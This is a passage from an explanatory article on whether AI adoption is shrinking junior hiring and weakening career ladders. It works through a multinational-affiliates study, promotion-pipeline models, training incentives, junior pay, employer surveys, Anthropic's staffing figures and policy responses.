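A fairly small difference in remote work could matter because the instrument calculation magnifies its effect. Suppose that a parent's decision leads 30% of its affiliates to use AI, as in the earlier invented example, and that adopting parents are also 20 percentage points more likely to allow remote work. If remote work lowers an affiliate's junior share by one point, it will lower the average across adopters' affiliates by 0.2 points. Dividing that by 0.30 gives 0.67 points, about a third of the study's 1.9, which would be wrongly attributed to AI. Remote work would need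 to have a larger effect, or differ more between the groups, to explain the whole result.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink could test whether remote work explains the fall by choosing controls whose parent companies offered as much remote work in 2021 and 2022 as the adopters did. They could also compare the timing of the losses with the dates of adoption. In Lambert and Schindler's data, junior hiring at remote-friendly firms fell mainly after 2022, so if remote work were the cause, affiliates whose parents adopted AI in 2025 should have started losing juniors relative to the controls about two years before adoption. Most of the loss should come after adoption if AI were the cause.

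## What the finding means for career ladders, and how it was received

The study's two most prominent announcements would give a new graduate rather different impressions. King's College London led with the reassuring *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally*, while the Bloomberg story in Business Standard ran under the worrying headline *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles*.

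The university built its headline on one of the study's least certain results. The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* calls the evidence for overall growth "suggestive" and the growth "modest", but the headline omits both qualifiers. "Globally" also overstates the scope of a study of multinationals' foreign affiliates. With the staff mix assumed earlier, an affiliate gains more than five seniors for every junior it loses, but the university's summary says senior recruitment came "at the expense of juniors", which sounds like one-for-one replacement.

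Bloomberg's headline is closer to the estimates, because the shift toward senior staff is the study's main result. But the study's main figures measure employment rather than hiring, and "mostly" overstates juniors' part in the growth. If the number of juniors fell, seniors account for all of the net growth. A more accurate headline would be "Junior share of staff falls at foreign offices of companies that adopt AI".

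Bloomberg quoted the paper but no outside economists or employers. The paper's contrast between "labor saving" and "labor expanding" AI is closer to Bloomberg's reading than to the university's. Bloomberg also reported that warnings about the dangers of AI models had overshadowed worries about jobs that month.

Some employers also expect AI to reduce their hiring of beginners. In the German survey by Rost and Stephany, 31.3% of managers expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, 5.5% expected an increase, and 63% expected no effect. Among large firms in the information economy, 43% expected to hire fewer beginners.

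### Junior jobs as training

A junior accountant who checks invoices does useful work and, after a few thousand of them, learns to spot the one that looks wrong. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives password resets, basic contract review and boilerplate code as similar examples. Each task is worth little by itself, but doing many of them teaches the judgment that senior work requires. If companies give these tasks to AI, they may save money now but run short of experienced people later.

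Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, turn this concern into a model. Some juniors become seniors in each period, and some seniors leave:

$$H_{t+1} = (1-d)H_t + pL_t$$

Here $H$ is the number of seniors, $L$ is the number of juniors, $d$ is the fraction of seniors who leave, and $p$ is the fraction of juniors who stay and become seniors. (The paper splits $p$ into a learning rate and a departure rate.) The number of seniors is stable when promotions equal departures, which requires

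$$\frac{L}{H} = \frac{d}{p}$$

This ratio doesn't depend on productivity. In the basic model, a company has a fixed amount of work, so AI that makes everyone more productive eventually reduces the number of juniors and the number of seniors by the same proportion. The number of juniors falls first because the seniors already on staff can do more of the work, so a fall in the junior share can be temporary.

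AI that helps juniors learn faster instead raises $p$, so the company permanently needs fewer juniors for each senior. Senior employment rises and junior employment falls, as in the 41-country study. But with a fixed amount of work, the company would gain fewer seniors than it lost juniors, because a senior gets more done than a junior. The study's headline figures most likely mean that companies gained more seniors than they lost juniors, so faster learning probably isn't the whole explanation.

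### A smaller intake over twenty years

Suppose a company has 300 juniors and 750 seniors (all numbers in this example are invented). Each year it promotes 10% of its juniors and another 10% leave, while 4% of its seniors retire or leave. It hires 60 juniors a year and no seniors from outside, so both groups stay the same size. Then it permanently cuts junior hiring to 45 a year.

| Years after the cut | Juniors | Promotions that year | Seniors | Junior share |
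|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 30 | 750 | 28.6% |
| 1 | 285 | 30 | 750 | 27.5% |
| 3 | 263 | 27 | 746 | 26.1% |
| 5 | 250 | 26 | 738 | 25.3% |
| 10 | 233 | 24 | 713 | 24.6% |
| 20 | 226 | 23 | 666 | 25.3% |
| Eventually | 225 | 22.5 | 562.5 | 28.6% |

The senior shortage takes decades to develop fully. After five years, the company has 17% fewer juniors but only 1.6% fewer seniors, so a manager could easily conclude that the cut had done no harm. The 41-country data end less than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, too soon to show the full shortage.

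The junior share is also a poor guide to the later stages. It rises between the tenth and twentieth years, even though the company has fewer juniors than before, because the number of seniors falls faster.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, uses a similar equation but adds a fixed delay before a new recruit can become a senior. If 3.3% of seniors leave each year, half of the eventual decline in the number of seniors occurs about 21 years after the first smaller cohort reaches seniority. Gan also separates the number of seniors from their skill. If people learn to judge work by doing it themselves, a company could promote as many people as before and still end up with seniors who are worse at judging work. Gan describes the delayed effects as untested.

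Demand for experienced people may rise long before the supply falls, because AI produces more work to check. Suppose software can check 20% of a company's drafts and its staff have time to check half of the rest, so that 60% are checked in total. If AI doubles the number of drafts and the number of staff stays the same, the company checks only 40%.

Friebel and colleagues show that a company's headcount could also swing. In one of their simulations, junior employment falls from about 43 to 1, rebounds to 40 in the next period, drops to 26 and settles near 30. They call the people who look for a first job during the hiring freeze a "lost cohort", while the next group benefits from the shortage of senior workers.

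Such large swings seem unlikely in practice. In that simulation, 41% of seniors leave in each period, so one period is more like a decade than a year, and most companies would notice a shortage sooner. The numbers oscillate only if a senior does more than $(1-d)/p$ times as much work as a junior. With the yearly rates in the example above, that threshold is 9.6.

### Reasons the ladder may hold

The decline in the 41-country study is much smaller than the one in the example. If the same company had 3% fewer juniors, it would promote about 29 people a year instead of 30. Having 6.7% more seniors would strain the company more, because it would need to replace 32 of them a year. A single company could quite easily close the gap of about three by promoting 11% of its juniors instead of 10%, or by recruiting three experienced people from outside.

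Faster learning would also help. If AI raised the yearly promotion rate from 10% to 12.5%, the company could replace its departing seniors with only 240 juniors. It is uncertain whether AI speeds up learning. Friebel and colleagues cite evidence that it helps customer-support workers become proficient faster, but also a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which students with unrestricted access to AI did better at first but worse in exams once they lost it. That is a concern for jobs that involve catching AI's mistakes, which requires knowing the subject.

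Companies may also create new entry routes for beginners. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* sketches a path for call centers in which a beginner supervises an AI voice agent, then handles the difficult calls it passes on, and later evaluates quality and designs conversations. The paper leaves open whether firms will invest in such paths or hire fewer juniors. Hale (2026), in *9 in 10 HR leaders believe AI will create new entry-level roles*, reports that 94% of the human-resources leaders in one survey expect new entry-level jobs over the next five years, mostly managing and supervising AI. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the German managers' plans for the next two years.

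Growth could also protect junior jobs. Friebel and colleagues extend their model to let new companies enter when AI lowers costs. If customers buy much more at lower prices, junior hiring rises at first, because the economy can't produce experienced workers quickly. But those juniors later become a surplus of seniors, and companies may then cut junior hiring.

Companies have their own reasons to keep training juniors, because people promoted from within know the clients, the systems and whom to ask. When Friebel and colleagues add this knowledge to the model, a company's value rises with the number of seniors it has promoted from within. But the modeled company still never hires extra juniors just to have more seniors later, because the future benefit is smaller than the wage it must pay now.

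### Why one company may train too few

A company that pays to train a junior may then lose that person to a competitor. Suppose three years of training costs a company €40,000 more than the trainee's work is worth, and the trainee then brings in €60,000 more than their pay if they stay. If 80% of trainees stay, the company can expect to get back €48,000 per trainee, but if competitors hire away half of them, it can expect only €30,000 and loses money on the training.

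In the second case, the skills still benefit the competitor, or the worker through higher pay, but not the company that paid for the training. Each employer may therefore prefer to leave training to others, although they would all be better off if each of them trained workers.

AI can make this problem worse even if no one changes jobs more often. If AI takes over €10,000 worth of the routine work trainees used to do, the cost of training rises to €50,000. The company then stops training even if 80% of trainees stay, because it can expect only €48,000 back.

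Trainees can bear part of the cost by accepting low pay. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, juniors accept lower pay because the job gives them a chance of a well-paid senior position. This works less well where there is a minimum wage or where rent takes most of a starting salary.

British employers report problems consistent with undertraining. Learning News' *Employers cut entry-level hiring as skills shortages rise* describes an Open University survey in which 57% of employers had skills shortages and 43% had hired fewer people over the past year. The two groups could in principle be entirely separate, since the percentages add up to 100.

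### Pay for junior workers

American evidence suggests that junior pay fell. It should have risen if companies had fewer juniors because fewer people wanted the jobs. The Spanish business school IESE (2025) summarizes a working paper by Mireia Giné, José Azar and Javier Sanz-Espín, which found that wages and job changes had declined in the industries most exposed to AI, especially among juniors.

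In another American study, pay for new positions after ChatGPT's release was 4.5% lower on average at firms exposed to AI than at firms with no exposure. Pay fell by 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level workers, while senior pay held steady or rose. Like the payroll study of young workers, this study measured exposure rather than adoption, so it can't show that using AI lowered pay.

In Denmark, by contrast, Bonin and colleagues found no change in wages at employers that had adopted AI. The two results may be compatible, because employers can lower the pay they offer new recruits far more easily than they can cut the pay of existing staff.

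Lower starting pay and fewer job changes would both protect junior jobs, but at the juniors' expense. Lower pay would make training cheaper. On a salary of €35,000, a 6.3% cut saves about €6,600 over three years, or roughly two-thirds of the extra €10,000 that AI added to the cost of training in the example. If juniors changed jobs less often, the company that trains them would lose fewer of them to competitors.

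### What employers say they have done

The Work Foundation, a research institute at Lancaster University, surveyed British employers. The university's *First steps* gives the sample as 1,001 senior business leaders, chosen to be nationally representative. *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*, also from the university, reports that 36% had reduced the number of entry-level jobs open to people aged 16 to 24 in the previous 12 months. The figure was 46% for large employers, 48% for medium-sized ones and 24% for small ones.

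Some 43% also said they had invested in AI or automation that reduced entry-level roles. That is more than the 36% who had cut entry-level jobs, which is odd unless some of the reductions came earlier or employers understood the two questions differently. The survey counts employers rather than jobs, so it shows that many employers blame technology but not how many jobs were lost to it. A bank that dropped one post out of 500 would count as much as a shop that dropped its only one. Large employers also have more entry-level jobs to cut, which may explain part of the difference by size.

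Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published unusually detailed figures on its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that juniors have made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires as its use of AI agents has grown. By August 2026, the interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. According to passages from the full report in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 21% of technical employees in early 2025 to 14% in mid-2026. Their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%.

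Those changes are much larger than the 1.9 points in the 41-country study, but they don't mean that Anthropic employs fewer juniors. The company tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. If all these changes covered the same period, a company that started with 100 people would have gone from about 13 junior technical employees to about 24. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian story, wrongly describes the fall in share from 21% to 14% as a drop in "headcount".

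In an April 2026 survey that Token Runner quotes, roughly one in three machine-learning managers and one in five software managers at Anthropic said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. A majority said they were hiring for different skills. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise, which fits the idea that AI makes experience more valuable.

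Anthropic is also unrepresentative of other employers. It sells the technology, uses it more than almost anyone and was growing extremely fast. The figures also have no comparison group to show whom it would have hired without AI. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing shortly before a possible stock-market listing. Still, a company trying to reassure the public about AI and jobs would have been unlikely to choose these figures.

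### What employers and governments have tried

Anthropic lists several measures for its staff, including stock ownership, a system to identify jobs at risk and moves into new roles within the company. It concedes in its report that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires". The measures only help people it already employs, and Anthropic also calls for government help with retraining and income support.

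Friebel and colleagues suggest that executives smooth out junior hiring when a steady supply of talent matters, instead of cutting it whenever the company has enough seniors. In the twenty-year example, that would mean hiring more than 45 juniors a year well before any shortage appeared. This would help a company most if its trainees rarely leave. If half of them left, much of the training would benefit competitors.

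Governments can change that calculation by spreading the cost of training across employers. If every employer pays into a fund and those that train can draw on it, a company saves less by leaving the training to others. Britain has charged large employers an apprenticeship levy since 2017. But employers can also use apprenticeships to train existing staff, so a levy doesn't guarantee more jobs for beginners.

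According to the Work Foundation's *Starting out*, the British government has also announced youth employment initiatives and commissioned the Milburn Review into why more young people are out of work and education. In the Work Foundation's employer survey, 76% of employers said businesses should do more to help young people into work, yet more than a third had just cut entry-level jobs. *First steps* argues that the initiatives will lead to lasting employment only if employers and policymakers work together to open more routes into work. The initiatives are aimed mainly at young people who are out of work and education. A graduate who takes a job in a café because a multinational's local office stopped hiring trainees would not be counted among them.
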